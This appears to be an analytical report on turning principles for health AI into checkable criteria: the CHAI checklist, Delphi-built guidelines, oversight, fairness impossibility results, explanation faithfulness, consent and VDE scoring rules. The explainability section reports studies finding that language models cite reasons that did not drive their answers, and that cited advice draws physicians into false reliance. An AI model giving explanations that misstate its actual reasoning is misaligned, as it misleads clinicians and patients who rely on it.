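The Coalition for Health AI's *Responsible AI Checklist (RAIC) for Health AI* (2024) is a draft with five areas: usefulness, usability and efficacy; fairness; safety; transparency and intelligibility; and privacy and security. Each area contains considerations, and each consideration leads to one or more yes/no questions. Teams answer the questions at four checkpoints:

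1. At the planning checkpoint, they define the problem and decide whether AI is worth its costs and risks.
2. At responsible AI checkpoint one, they decide whether the tool is ready for a small pilot.
3. At checkpoint two, they decide whether to extend it from the pilot to full use.
4. At checkpoint three, which they repeat at intervals, they review the tool while it is in use.

Every question has a code that shows its place in the checklist. In LS2.F.C1.EC3, "LS2" is the second stage of the life cycle, which is design, "F" is fairness, "C1" is the first consideration in that area, and "EC3" is the third question under it. This question is whether the team will systematically compare real-world or clinical outcomes across all relevant social groups. The two questions before it are whether the team has chosen and justified an outcome to measure, and whether it will be able to measure that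 outcome in time.

Many questions have several codes because CHAI merged overlapping questions. The question of whether staff can get an explanation of the tool's thresholds and recommendations has five codes, from both safety and transparency. The checklist is therefore structured more like a graph than a tree, although it is laid out as a table.

Such a long list can catch errors that a shorter one would miss. Five of the pre-pilot questions concern proxies, and two of those give the example of using cost to decide who gets extra care, which is the error Obermeyer and colleagues found. A hospital that answered these questions honestly would have had to check for that error.

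But many questions fall far short of the working test of checkability. One requires a single answer on legal and ethical preparation, covering transparency rules, product recalls, lawsuits, insurance and consent. Others depend on words such as "comprehensive", "adequate" and "thoroughly". Simply counting the yeses also gives a meaningless total, because a "yes" is sometimes a warning sign, as when the question is whether using a proxy could exclude disadvantaged groups.

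CHAI divides the work between a reporter and a reviewer. The reporter collects evidence from the people who have it, such as data engineers and nurses, and enters it in the checklist. The reviewer, often an executive of the same organisation, then judges whether the evidence meets each criterion. CHAI considers additional outside review ideal but does not require it. The reviewer uses the answers to decide whether the project should go ahead, without a set pass mark.

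Before answering the questions, the team also records the tool's risk level. A licensed clinician assigns it to one of IMDRF's classes, from I (lowest) to IV. Sepsis is a critical condition, so a sepsis alarm that "informs" treatment is in class II and one that "drives" it is in class III.

### An asthma tool that gets a "partial"

The Coalition for Health AI illustrates how the roles work with a tool that uses electronic records to predict which children's asthma will flare up. The example uses question LS2.F.C1.EC3, on comparing outcomes between groups.

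The reporter writes that emergency admissions fell overall after the hospital began using the tool. Outcomes were similar for all groups except Black patients, who had more emergency admissions after discharge than the majority group at the same risk threshold. The reporter links to the bias assessment.

Four days later, the reviewer fills in three columns. The reviewer enters "partial" for whether the reporter has provided evidence, and asks which threshold the team chose and why. The reviewer then writes under limitations and adverse outcomes that Black patients do worse at the chosen threshold, and enters "partial" again under "criteria met".

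Someone who sees only the second "partial" cannot tell what it means. The question is whether the team will compare outcomes, and the team has already done so, so the literal answer is yes, however bad the result. The reviewer may have marked the team down because the threshold was missing from the evidence, or because Black children had worse outcomes. The missing threshold needs only a paragraph of explanation, while the worse outcomes may need a new threshold or a new model.

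Another question in the example is whether the team will be able to measure the outcome in time. The reviewer accepts all the evidence but still enters "partial" because the team has not justified its choice of outcome. That justification belongs to a separate question under the same consideration. A second reviewer who kept to the wording could reasonably have answered "yes" to both questions.

The free text is more useful than the ratings because it records that Black children had worse outcomes, the finding a hospital most needs to know before it expands the tool. A checklist with only a yes/no column would have left out this finding.

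### How experts chose the criteria

ALTAI was revised after a pilot with more than 350 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *AI HLEG*. DataEthics.eu's *New assessment list for trustworthy AI* mentions fifty in-depth interviews with companies and two public questionnaires. Such feedback is a good way to find questions that companies cannot understand or answer, but it is less reliable for finding questions they would rather avoid.

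FUTURE-AI and CHAI both used a modified Delphi process, in which experts vote and comment over several rounds. FUTURE-AI had seven:

| Round | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 clinicians, data scientists and engineers from European medical imaging projects | 55 recommendations |
| 2 | 72 experts, in an online survey | 22 recommendations and 16 disputed points |
| 3 | All members | 30 recommendations, for all of healthcare instead of imaging alone |
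| 4 | All members, in writing | Clearer wording, and separate grades for prototypes and tools in use |
| 5 | All members | Comments on the draft paper, with examples added |
| 6 | 44 new experts, including patient advocates | Votes and comments on each recommendation |
| 7 | Four online meetings in June 2023 | Agreement on the remaining disputes |

In a final vote, the consortium's 117 experts from 50 countries approved every recommendation with less than 5% disagreement.

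CHAI's expert groups for each area first drew up considerations and questions from existing work. CHAI then surveyed its wider community. A consideration got into the checklist if at least 50% of respondents rated it "extremely important", or if a second round of discussion raised it to that level. Considerations that fell short of this, but that at least 65% rated either "extremely important" or "very important", went into a separate table outside the checklist.

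This rule can favour a divisive consideration over a popular one. A consideration that 50% of respondents rate extremely important is included even if the other 50% see no point in it. One that 49% rate extremely important and 45% rate very important is left out unless the discussion leads to its inclusion, even though 94% of respondents support it.

Votes like these are reasonable evidence that a list covers what experts worry about. FUTURE-AI's contributors also came from a range of countries, which makes its recommendations less likely to suit only rich hospitals. But the vote measures agreement among people who joined the project and co-wrote the paper, and those who disliked the whole approach had little reason to join.

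A high vote does not make an item checkable either, and voting can make a list less checkable. In the second round, Lekadir and colleagues dropped recommendations that drew strong criticism, particularly those that specified a method. "Use representative data" is easy for 117 people to support, but someone will object to almost any exact figure or technique. The experts also rejected a recommendation that third parties should carry out clinical evaluations, because they thought it impractical at scale, especially where resources are scarce. The concern is fair, but independent evaluation is one of the best safeguards against developers assessing their own products.

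The vote also does not show that tools that follow the recommendations are better for patients, because it recorded experts' opinions about importance. Showing a benefit to patients would require comparing tools.

Patients had a small part in FUTURE-AI and the CHAI checklists. FUTURE-AI's account first mentions patient advocates in round six, when the list already had 30 recommendations. The final list also had 30, so the advocates could improve the wording but had little influence on which topics it covered. CHAI lists patients among the people AI tools affect and suggests consulting patient advocates, but in its examples the reporters and reviewers are executives and technical staff. One question in the CHAI checklists is whether the team has a documented rationale for how much information about the tool patients can see, so a hospital that had documented its reason for telling them nothing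 could answer yes.

In *AI for IMPACTS Framework for Evaluating the Long-Term Real-World Impacts*, Jacob, Brasier and colleagues (2025) derived seven clusters and 28 sub-criteria from 44 published studies, without a vote. Cost has its own cluster, whereas FUTURE-AI covers it mostly in one recommendation on usability. A literature review can pick up topics that a panel would overlook, but it depends on what researchers have chosen to study. This one also excluded tools meant only for patients. One researcher coded the studies and another checked the work, but they chose not to measure agreement between coders. The team plans a Delphi process next.

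### Human oversight in three hierarchies

All three lists require human oversight, but they put it in different places and mean different things by it.

| | Place in the hierarchy | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| ALTAI | Half of the first requirement, with human agency | People's freedom to decide for themselves |
| FUTURE-AI | One of five recommendations on usability | Interfaces for checking and correcting output |
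| CHAI | Three questions under safety | A person who can override the tool, and a record of each override |

ALTAI has 19 questions on agency and oversight, according to *Human Agency and Oversight*. The 2019 draft included questions about whether the system could interfere with users' decisions in unintended ways, and whether there was a stop button or another safe way to abort an operation. The ethics guidelines behind ALTAI distinguish several kinds of oversight. Moreno-Sánchez, Del Ser and colleagues (2025), in *A Design Framework for operationalizing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, describe a "human in the loop" as someone who can intervene in decisions, and a "human in command" as someone who oversees the whole system and controls its use.

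Under FUTURE-AI, developers design for oversight by building an interface that lets clinicians check the input and results, flag errors or implausible explanations, and overrule a prediction. This is only "recommended" for a research prototype.

CHAI's version is the narrowest and the easiest to check. CHAI asks whether the workflow includes a designated person who can contest or override the output, and whether the system keeps a record when a user departs from its recommendation. If no such person exists, CHAI asks whether the organisation could add one. On a ward where the charge nurse can dismiss the sepsis alarm, an assessor could answer the first two questions within minutes by dismissing a test alert and looking for it in the log.

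Those answers would not show whether the nurse dismisses the right alerts. The physicians in the experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues could reject the program's advice and still often missed the best treatment. A hospital could meet all of CHAI's conditions on oversight and have the same problem.

Moreno-Sánchez and colleagues suggest measuring oversight more directly. Assessors could give clinicians realistic cases and see whether they can intervene effectively, count how often and how fast they intervene on the ward, and survey them on whether they feel able to intervene. The realistic cases are the best measure because the assessors know when the tool is wrong. The number of interventions is hard to interpret, since a nurse may never override an alarm either because it is very accurate or because they have stopped thinking about it.

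The demand for human oversight grows when someone works it out in detail. The EDPS (2026), which supervises data protection in EU institutions, devotes a whole checklist to human oversight of automated decisions. The institutions use it to rate how mature their own arrangements are, and the EDPS warns that it is not a formal test of compliance.

### Branching by stakeholder and stage of care

A list organised by principle does not necessarily show who has to act. Moreno-Sánchez and colleagues start from ALTAI's seven requirements and also divide them by stage of care (screening, diagnosis, prognosis or treatment) and by the people involved (patients, clinicians, healthcare providers, regulators and developers). For each requirement, they record whether each party is responsible for it, uses it, monitors it, contributes to it, is affected by it or only needs to know about it, and they give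 the requirement a priority of "must", "should" or "could".

Human agency and oversight has eleven requirements: five "must", four "should" and two "could". For example, keeping the final decision with the clinician is a "must", while letting the patient consent to whether the doctor uses the tool's output is only a "could". ALTAI covers human autonomy broadly, but this ranking protects doctors' autonomy much more firmly than patients'.

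The table of roles is useful because it reveals odd assignments that a plain list would hide. Being "responsible" for a requirement means being accountable for putting it into practice. The table makes patients responsible for ensuring that they have a way to control how the system uses their data, while developers only contribute. It also makes clinicians responsible for not being manipulated by the tool. Both duties fall on the people the requirements are supposed to protect, who cannot change the software.

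Dividing care into stages makes no difference to this principle, because all eleven requirements apply to every stage. The rule that clinicians must always have the final say is also hard to reconcile with the framework's diagrams for screening and treatment, in which the program can make an automated decision, such as referring someone for diagnosis, without a doctor's involvement. A hospital that wanted to automate part of its screening would have to decide whether to follow the rule or the diagrams.

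### CHAI compared with South Korea's guideline

*A Structured Comparison of the Coalition for Health AI Responsible AI Guide* (2026) grades CHAI's guide and tools alongside the Trustworthy AI guideline from South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT. Seven experts, four in the United States and three in South Korea, rated each on seven dimensions from 1 (absent) to 5 (comprehensive), first alone and then in a discussion that had to end in full agreement. None of them scored a document they had written or governed.

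| Dimension | CHAI | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Core principles | 4 | 5 |
| Coverage of the life cycle | 4 | 5 |
| Design and tools | 4 | 3 |
| Governance | 3 | 5 |
| Range of stakeholders | 4 | 4 |
| Operational maturity | 2 | 4 |
| Public accessibility | 5 | 3 |

This pattern is mostly to be expected, because a ministry can assign duties and has legislation behind it, while CHAI relies on organisations to volunteer. However, CHAI publishes more detailed tools, and anyone can read them. It scored 2 for maturity because its guide was still a draft with little uptake, although its work with the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, may change that. Patients had a limited role in both. The experts graded documents, so the scores do not show which guideline leads to safer tools.

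How far the experts agreed before their discussion is more informative for anyone who writes criteria. The study measures this with Fleiss' kappa, where P is the share of pairs of raters who gave the same score and Pₑ the share expected by chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The study reports 0.64 for CHAI and 0.47 for the Korean guideline, and describes this as moderate to substantial agreement. Recalculating kappa from the published ratings instead gives about 0.49 for CHAI and 0.43 for the Korean guideline. For both sets of ratings together, kappa is 0.47 and the simple share of agreeing pairs is 0.64. These match the two reported figures, so the study may have mislabeled them. If so, agreement was only moderate for both.

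The experts disagreed most over the core principles of the Korean guideline. Five gave it a 5, meaning that it consistently turns a broad set of principles into guidance people can act on. The other two gave it a 3, meaning that it names several principles but does not put them into operation. All seven had read the same documents and used the same written definitions of the scores. The group settled on a 5 after discussion.

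## Why fairness, explainability and autonomy resist conversion

More precise definitions might have brought those seven experts closer together before they talked, but fairness, explainability and autonomy also pose problems that better wording does not solve. Reasonable criteria for fairness can contradict each other. An assessor can easily check that a tool gives explanations, but not whether the explanations are true or help anyone. The easiest evidence of autonomy to collect is a patient's signature, but patients can sign without understanding the tool or having an alternative.

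### When fairness criteria conflict

Suppose a hospital tests two groups of 1,000 patients for a disease. The disease affects 20% of group A and 10% of group B. The test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Missed | 40 | 20 |
| Wrongly flagged | 80 | 90 |
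| Share of the group flagged | 24% | 17% |
| PPV | 160 / 240 = 67% | 80 / 170 = 47% |

The test finds the same share of sick patients in both groups and wrongly flags the same share of healthy ones, so it meets the fairness criterion called error rate balance. But its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of positive results that are correct, is 67% in group A and 47% in group B. The test therefore fails predictive parity, which requires the same PPV in each group. If every positive result led to surgery, more than half of the operations in group B would be unnecessary, compared with a third in group A.

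The statistical parity difference, FUTURE-AI's example of a fairness measure, is 0.07 here (24% minus 17%), which is within the guideline's limit. A company that can choose its own measure could therefore report either a pass or a fail for the same test.

The hospital cannot escape this conflict by adjusting the test. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, links the measures in one equation, where p is the prevalence, FPR the false positive rate (1 − specificity) and FNR the false negative rate (1 − sensitivity):

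FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV but different prevalence, they cannot also have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate, except in extreme cases such as a test with no false positives. To raise group B's PPV to 67% while still finding 80% of its sick patients, the hospital would have to cut the group's false positive rate from 10% to 4.4%, or from 90 false alarms to 40. Healthy patients in group A would then be more than twice as likely as those in group B to get a false alarm, which they could reasonably call unfair.

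Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for tools that give each person a probability. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: among patients with a score of 30%, for example, 30% have the disease in each group.
- Balance for the positive class: patients with the disease have the same average score in both groups.
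- Balance for the negative class: patients without the disease have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the tool predicts perfectly or the disease is equally common in both groups. The reason takes a few lines of algebra. If scores are calibrated, the average score in a group equals its prevalence. Let y be the average score of patients with the disease and x the average of those without it. Then, in each group:

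p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, so x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

In the example, p/(1 − p) is 1/4 for group A and 1/9 for group B. If sick patients score 0.6 on average in both groups, healthy patients must average 0.10 in group A and 0.044 in group B. The healthy patients' averages can be equal only if sick patients average 1 and healthy patients average 0, which is perfect prediction.

Kleinberg and colleagues show that allowing a small tolerance does not remove the conflict, because a tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the rates are nearly equal. The result also applies to doctors who estimate risks without software. Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend which condition to give up.

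Both papers respond to a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The tool's maker replied that a high rating was equally likely to be right for both groups. Both claims were accurate, but the tool could not have met both standards of fairness because the recorded reoffending rates differed, at 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

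Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". In criminal justice a high score usually brings a penalty, but in medicine it may bring help, a burden or both. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* warns that the standard definitions of fairness need care in healthcare because patient populations and the consequences of errors differ. If a positive result leads only to a blood test, missed cases are the main danger, and it makes sense to require equal sensitivity across groups. If it leads to major surgery, a low PPV in one group matters much more. The right criterion therefore depends on what happens after the result, which someone writing a general checklist cannot know.

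### A fair prediction of the wrong outcome

The impossibility results assume that everyone agrees on the outcome to predict. That outcome can be the wrong one, as in the model that used healthcare costs as a proxy for need, described earlier as a failure of construct validity. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the model's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. By industry estimates, health organisations apply tools of this kind to about 200 million Americans a year.

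The model would have passed several plausible fairness checks. It did not use race as an input, and its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059.

At the score that triggered automatic enrolment in the support programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of conditions, so a model that predicted costs accurately was bound to underestimate their needs. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the proportion of selected patients who were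 Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the outcome each model predicted. The table shows what each model's top 3% of patients accounted for.

| Outcome predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
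| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models differ only moderately in how well they find expensive or ill patients, but the share of Black patients varies nearly twofold across them. Someone who compared only their accuracy could consider the choice of outcome a technical detail.

Obermeyer and colleagues then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. Predicting a combination of health and cost instead of cost alone reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

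New York regulators told UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary sold the tool, to stop using it unless the company could show that it did not discriminate. According to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019), the company answered that the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". That is true, so checking whether a model performs as designed is not enough to rule out discrimination. The American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* describes a 2024 federal rule that prohibits discrimination through tools that support decisions about patient care and requires health organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify where they use such tools.

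Newer methods look for badly chosen outcomes before anyone uses a model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests one such method, AEquity, on the same choice between costs and chronic conditions, and reports that 1,024 patients were enough to identify the less biased outcome. Someone still has to suggest a better outcome for the comparison.

### Explanations that are unfaithful or unhelpful

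Goktas and Grzybowski (2025), in *Shaping the Future of Healthcare*, describe a hypothetical screening program for diabetic retinopathy that is "explainable through heatmaps and confidence scores". A heatmap colours the parts of an image that supposedly most influenced the output. They also propose "explainability scores" to measure trustworthiness. An assessor could confirm within a minute that the program produces heatmaps, but would need much more work to find out whether they show how the program reached its output, or whether they help doctors notice its mistakes.

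An explanation is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the output. Many methods fall short of this because of how they work. The Council of Europe points out that developers often build a second, simpler model that imitates the original and present the imitation as an explanation.

Language models give reasons in fluent prose, which can be even more misleading. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested whether the medical concepts that such models cited had driven their answers. Only 19.2% of the cited symptoms had, and the best category, anatomy, reached only 31.8%. In one example, a model's answer depended on heart defects, a hormone deficiency and a genetic syndrome, but the model also cited unusual physical features and the mother's substance use, which had no real influence. A checklist item on consistency would not reveal the problem, because one of the models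 was highly consistent even though the concepts it cited often had not driven its answers.

Even a faithful explanation may not improve anyone's decisions. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with a program's prediction and 88.5% with the prediction and a heatmap. The increase from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias, which means much of the evidence for explanations is weak.

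Explanations also often fail to protect doctors from bad advice. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a study of 457 clinicians who diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure. When a biased program gave them advice with explanations, their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. This drop combines the effects of the advice and the explanations, so it does not show that the explanations themselves did harm.

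Other evidence suggests that supporting material can make doctors more willing to follow advice whether it is right or wrong. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports on 46 physicians whose accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with a language model's help. It also compares advice with and without a supporting citation:

| | Without citation | With citation |
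|---|---|---|
| Physician was wrong and adopted the correct advice | 34% | 77% |
| Physician was right and resisted the incorrect advice | 92% | 35% |

If these rates held generally, citations would lead to more correct decisions only when the program was right in more than 57% of the disagreements in which one side was right. An item that covers only whether a tool cites its sources would not distinguish good programs, which easily exceed that threshold, from poor ones that fall short.

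Some explanations do help. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites an experiment in which radiologists were more accurate with explanations based on features of the individual image than with those based on general prototypes. In another study it cites, less experienced clinicians benefited the most and experts did not benefit significantly. But inexperience can make people easier to mislead. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes skin diagnosis experiments in which explanations made lay people more inclined to follow the program uncritically, while experienced physicians were better at resisting its errors.

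A better item would therefore test the explanation on the people who will use it:

> In a trial with realistic cases, some with wrong advice, do this hospital's doctors reject more of the wrong advice when they see the explanations, without rejecting more of the right advice?

Testing whether explanations make doctors more accurate is possible but expensive, and the result may change with the program, the format or the doctors' experience. Asking doctors for their opinion is cheaper but unreliable, because they may say they are sceptical of AI advice and still follow it. The test also covers only one purpose of explanations. A patient who wants to contest a decision needs to know the real reason for it, whether or not knowing it makes doctors more accurate.

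### Consent, understanding and choice

Suppose a hospital uses ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, and asks every patient to sign a form agreeing to the use of prediction software. Two assessors who count the signatures will get the same number. The count shows that patients received the form, but they may have signed it in a pile of admission papers without reading it.

The hospital could check more than the signature:

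| Question | Possible evidence | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Did she agree? | A signed form | She may not know what she signed |
| Did she understand? | She explains in her own words what the program predicts and how that affects her treatment | She may have had no alternative |
| Did she have a choice? | Patients who refused the program still got a full assessment from a specialist | She may have felt pressure from her doctor or family, or never heard of another option |

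Each row is closer to autonomy than the one above it but takes more work to check. Even the last can miss a choice that someone else has made for the patient. Suppose ADNEX estimates a woman's risk of cancer at 12%. Her surgeon, using the usual threshold of 10%, tells her that she is in the high-risk group, and she agrees to the more extensive operation. At a threshold of 20%, she would have been in the low-risk group. Clinicians disagree about the right threshold, and a woman who hopes to have children might choose differently from one whose sister died of ovarian cancer. The patient could understand the form without knowing that the threshold was open to question.

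The Council of Europe suggests setting standards for what doctors tell patients about an AI system's recommendation. Article 5 of its Oviedo Convention, a treaty on human rights and medicine, covers informed consent, but the official commentary's list of what patients should know is incomplete. The Council favours simple explanations that contrast the patient's result with another possible one. A doctor could tell the woman with a 12% risk, for example, that a different threshold would have led to different advice.

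Better information improves the second row of the table, but a strict test of understanding can work against autonomy. Some patients do not want the details and ask a doctor they trust to decide. Making them pass a test first would override a decision that is theirs to make. A low score on understanding can therefore mean either that the hospital failed to inform a patient or that it respected her wishes, and an assessor cannot tell which without talking to her.

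Individual consent may be impractical for a sepsis alarm, because the program scans the records of everyone on the ward. Patients' control then depends more on what the hospital tells the public and whether it listens to objections. The Council of Europe proposes a public register of medical AI systems for this reason. A register is easy to check, but it informs patients without giving them a way to refuse.

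### The critique of principles in AI ethics

These difficulties are part of a wider argument about whether principles can guide AI development at all. The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt set out an influential version in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), which Heuser, Steil and Salloch (2025), in *AI Ethics beyond Principles*, summarise. Mittelstadt argues that principles work in medicine because of what surrounds them:

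- Doctors share the aim of helping patients and have a duty to put patients' interests first. AI developers have no common aim or duty of this kind.
- Medicine has a long professional history, which has given doctors shared norms about what good practice is. AI development does not.
- Medicine has ways to put principles into practice, such as ethics committees, licensing and professional boards. In AI these are new or missing.
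- Doctors answer to courts and professional bodies for what they do, whereas accountability in AI development is often less clear.

A doctor applying "do no harm" can draw on training and colleagues, and knows that a board can take away their licence. Software engineers may have no such training, colleagues or licensing board, and they work for companies that need to sell the product.

The argument applies less to clinical AI than to AI in general, because medical device law already binds manufacturers. It could also be a reason to write more criteria, because people without a shared professional culture need more explicit instructions. But instructions cannot create a duty to follow them. Heuser and colleagues note that developers often ignore the codes of conduct and design standards they already have, possibly because of poor education in ethics and strong commercial pressure.

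Heuser and colleagues' own criticism goes further and would apply even if every developer were conscientious. Following the philosopher Rahel Jaeggi, they use the term "life forms" for the shared practices through which people are born, raise children, fall ill, care for each other and die. They call the world made up of these practices the "life-world". The practices contain ideas of a good life that no list of principles captures.

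One account distinguishes three kinds of reasoning in a medical decision. An algorithm relates the case to many other decisions, and a doctor applies a general medical rule to it. Patients and their families have to work out how to go on with their interrupted lives. For example, a program might follow the guidelines and recommend the treatment with the best survival rate to an 80-year-old man. The treatment would keep him in hospital for weeks, but he wants to be at home with his wife, who has dementia. The recommendation could meet every criterion for accuracy, safety and fairness and still be wrong for him.

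They also argue, following Ludwig Wittgenstein, that principles do not contain the rules for their own application. A rule for applying a rule would need a further rule, so at some point people have to rely on common practice and judgement. Checklists have the same limit, because someone has to decide whether a datasheet is "detailed" or a threshold is reasonable, and a longer checklist only moves that decision elsewhere.

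Heuser and colleagues want to supplement principles by training developers and clinicians in moral judgement and having teams make more decisions jointly. This is sensible, but they offer no way to tell whether a judgement was good. The cost model shows why such a test is needed. Doctors made the final decisions about who joined the programme, and 19.2% of the patients they enrolled were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%. Obermeyer and colleagues calculate that choosing the sickest patients at each score would have given 26.9%. The doctors could use their judgement and their knowledge of their patients, but they corrected little of the bias, and it took a statistical comparison to find it.

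### The case for keeping criteria

Written criteria can clarify a disagreement even when they cannot settle it. While the two sides in the COMPAS dispute argued only over whether the tool was "biased" or "fair", it was unclear what they disagreed about. Researchers then wrote down the definitions, which showed that the two sides were making different demands and that no adjustment to the tool would meet both. A hospital that has to state which fairness measure it uses, and report the others too, gives patients something specific to object to.

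People can also revise a written criterion when it turns out to be wrong. The choice of cost as the outcome was explicit, so Obermeyer and colleagues could identify it and the manufacturer could try another outcome. An experienced manager's unspoken sense of who "needs" extra help might be just as biased and much harder to correct. But revision depends on someone checking for errors, and in this case outside researchers with unusually good access to the data did so.

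Where no measure is adequate, an item can require people to deliberate. The Council of Europe wants its standards to leave room for local judgement on acceptable trade-offs between groups of patients. For the test at the start of this section, such an item might be:

> Before choosing the threshold, did a panel that included patients from both groups see the error rates and predictive values for each group, decide which differences to accept, and publish its reasons?

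An assessor can answer this from the minutes and the published statement. The panel might still make a poor decision, or approve whatever the hospital had already planned. But a patient in group B whose positive result has a 47% chance of being correct could at least find out who accepted that figure and why.

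## Combining the answers: averages, weights and vetoes

A hospital that has answered every item about a sepsis alarm still has to decide from those answers whether to use it. The CHAI checklist leaves this step to a reviewer's judgement. Other methods use an aggregation rule, a fixed procedure that turns the answers into a rating of each criterion, each principle or the whole tool. Two people who apply the same rule to the same answers get the same rating. The rule also determines how far a strength in one area can make up for a weakness in another, which is both a moral and a mathematical question.

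### The scoring rule in the VDE standard

Hauschke and Hildebrandt give a complete rule in VDE SPEC 90012, the standard that grades each item from A to G. Each grade has a score, from 0 for A (the best) to 6 for G. If a product has several parts, such as three data sets, the item gets the worst grade among them. Assessors leave out items marked "skippable" when they don't apply, for instance some privacy items when the product collects no personal data.

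The assessor then works out each criterion in this order:

1. Check the negative anchors. A negative anchor is an item that states a necessary condition. If its grade is G, the whole criterion gets a G and the calculation stops. With any better grade, it counts as an ordinary item.
2. Check the positive anchors, which state sufficient conditions. If one has an A, the whole criterion gets an A. Otherwise it too counts as an ordinary item.
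3. Average the scores of all the items that apply, round the result to a whole number and turn it back into a grade. An A and a B average 0.5, which rounds to 1, a B.

The grade for a value, such as privacy, is the rounded average of the grades for its criteria. All criteria count equally, and there are no anchors at this level. The standard does not combine the five values into a total.

### How a veto gets lost

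Suppose a company sells a program that reads chest X-rays. It can justify its claim that the training images contain no personal data, but it handles the accounts of the doctors who use the program in a way that breaks the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Its privacy grades could look like this:

| Criterion | Answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| P1, process for handling data | Does the organisation comply with the GDPR? No (G) | 6 |
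| P2, protection of personal data | No personal data in the data set (A); no measures against extracting data from the program (G) or against attacks (G) | 0 |
| P3, consent and information | All A | 0 |

The average is 6/3 = 2, so a company that breaks data protection law gets a C for privacy.

P2 gets an A despite two Gs because its first item is a positive anchor, the only one marked in the standard's tables. Without it, P2 would average 4, which is an E. The anchor is defensible, since nobody can steal personal data that isn't there, but the grade for the whole criterion then depends on one justification being right.

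The tables don't label any item as a negative anchor, but the GDPR question works like one because it is the only item under P1. A real negative anchor would have the same weakness. It can force a criterion down to G, but that G is then averaged with the scores of the other criteria. If all the others are A, a single G gives reliability, which has two criteria, a D, and gives privacy, which has three, and transparency, which has four, a C. The effect of a veto therefore depends on how many criteria the standard happens to list for each value.

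Averaging can hide a serious failure even earlier if no anchor covers it. One of the eight items in the first reliability criterion is whether the developer has assessed the product's risks and classified the possible harms. A developer who has done neither gets a G for that item. If the other seven items get As, the criterion averages 0.75 and gets a B. If the second criterion gets an A, reliability as a whole also gets a B. Medical device law would still require a risk assessment, but a buyer who saw only the label would not know that it was missing.

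One simple fix would be to let a failed anchor fail the value as well. A milder one would be to cap the value's grade at, for example, one grade above its worst criterion. The standard has no pass mark, so a hospital may set its own minimum grades. It should set them for criteria or items, because a value's grade can hide the failure the hospital is worried about.

### Weights by pairwise comparison

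Averaging items equally within each criterion can still give them unequal weights in the overall grade. Fairness in the VDE standard has three equally weighted criteria, with seven, two and three items. Before rounding, the item on harmful bias in the data therefore contributes 1/21 of the fairness grade (a third of a seventh), while the item on disposing of electronic waste contributes 1/9. The waste item counts more than twice as much because its criterion has fewer items, and probably nobody chose that difference deliberately.

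The analytic hierarchy process makes the choice of weights explicit. The American mathematician Thomas Saaty developed it in the 1970s. Assessors compare criteria two at a time, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important), because this is easier than weighing all of them at once. Suppose a clinician judges safety to be 3 times as important as fairness and 5 times as important as transparency, and fairness 3 times as important as transparency:

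| | Safety | Fairness | Transparency | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.637 |
| Fairness | 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 0.258 |
| Transparency | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.105 |

Each criterion's weight is the cube root of the product of the three numbers in its row, divided by the sum of the three cube roots. For safety, the cube root of 1 × 3 × 5 is 2.47. The other rows give 1 and 0.41, so the weight of safety is 2.47/3.87, or 0.637. Saaty's original method uses a calculation from matrix algebra, which can give slightly different weights when there are more than three criteria.

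These judgements are not quite consistent. If safety is 3 times as important as fairness, and fairness 3 times as important as transparency, safety should be 9 times as important as transparency, not 5. The consistency ratio (CR) measures how serious such contradictions are:

CI = (λ − n)/(n − 1), and CR = CI/RI

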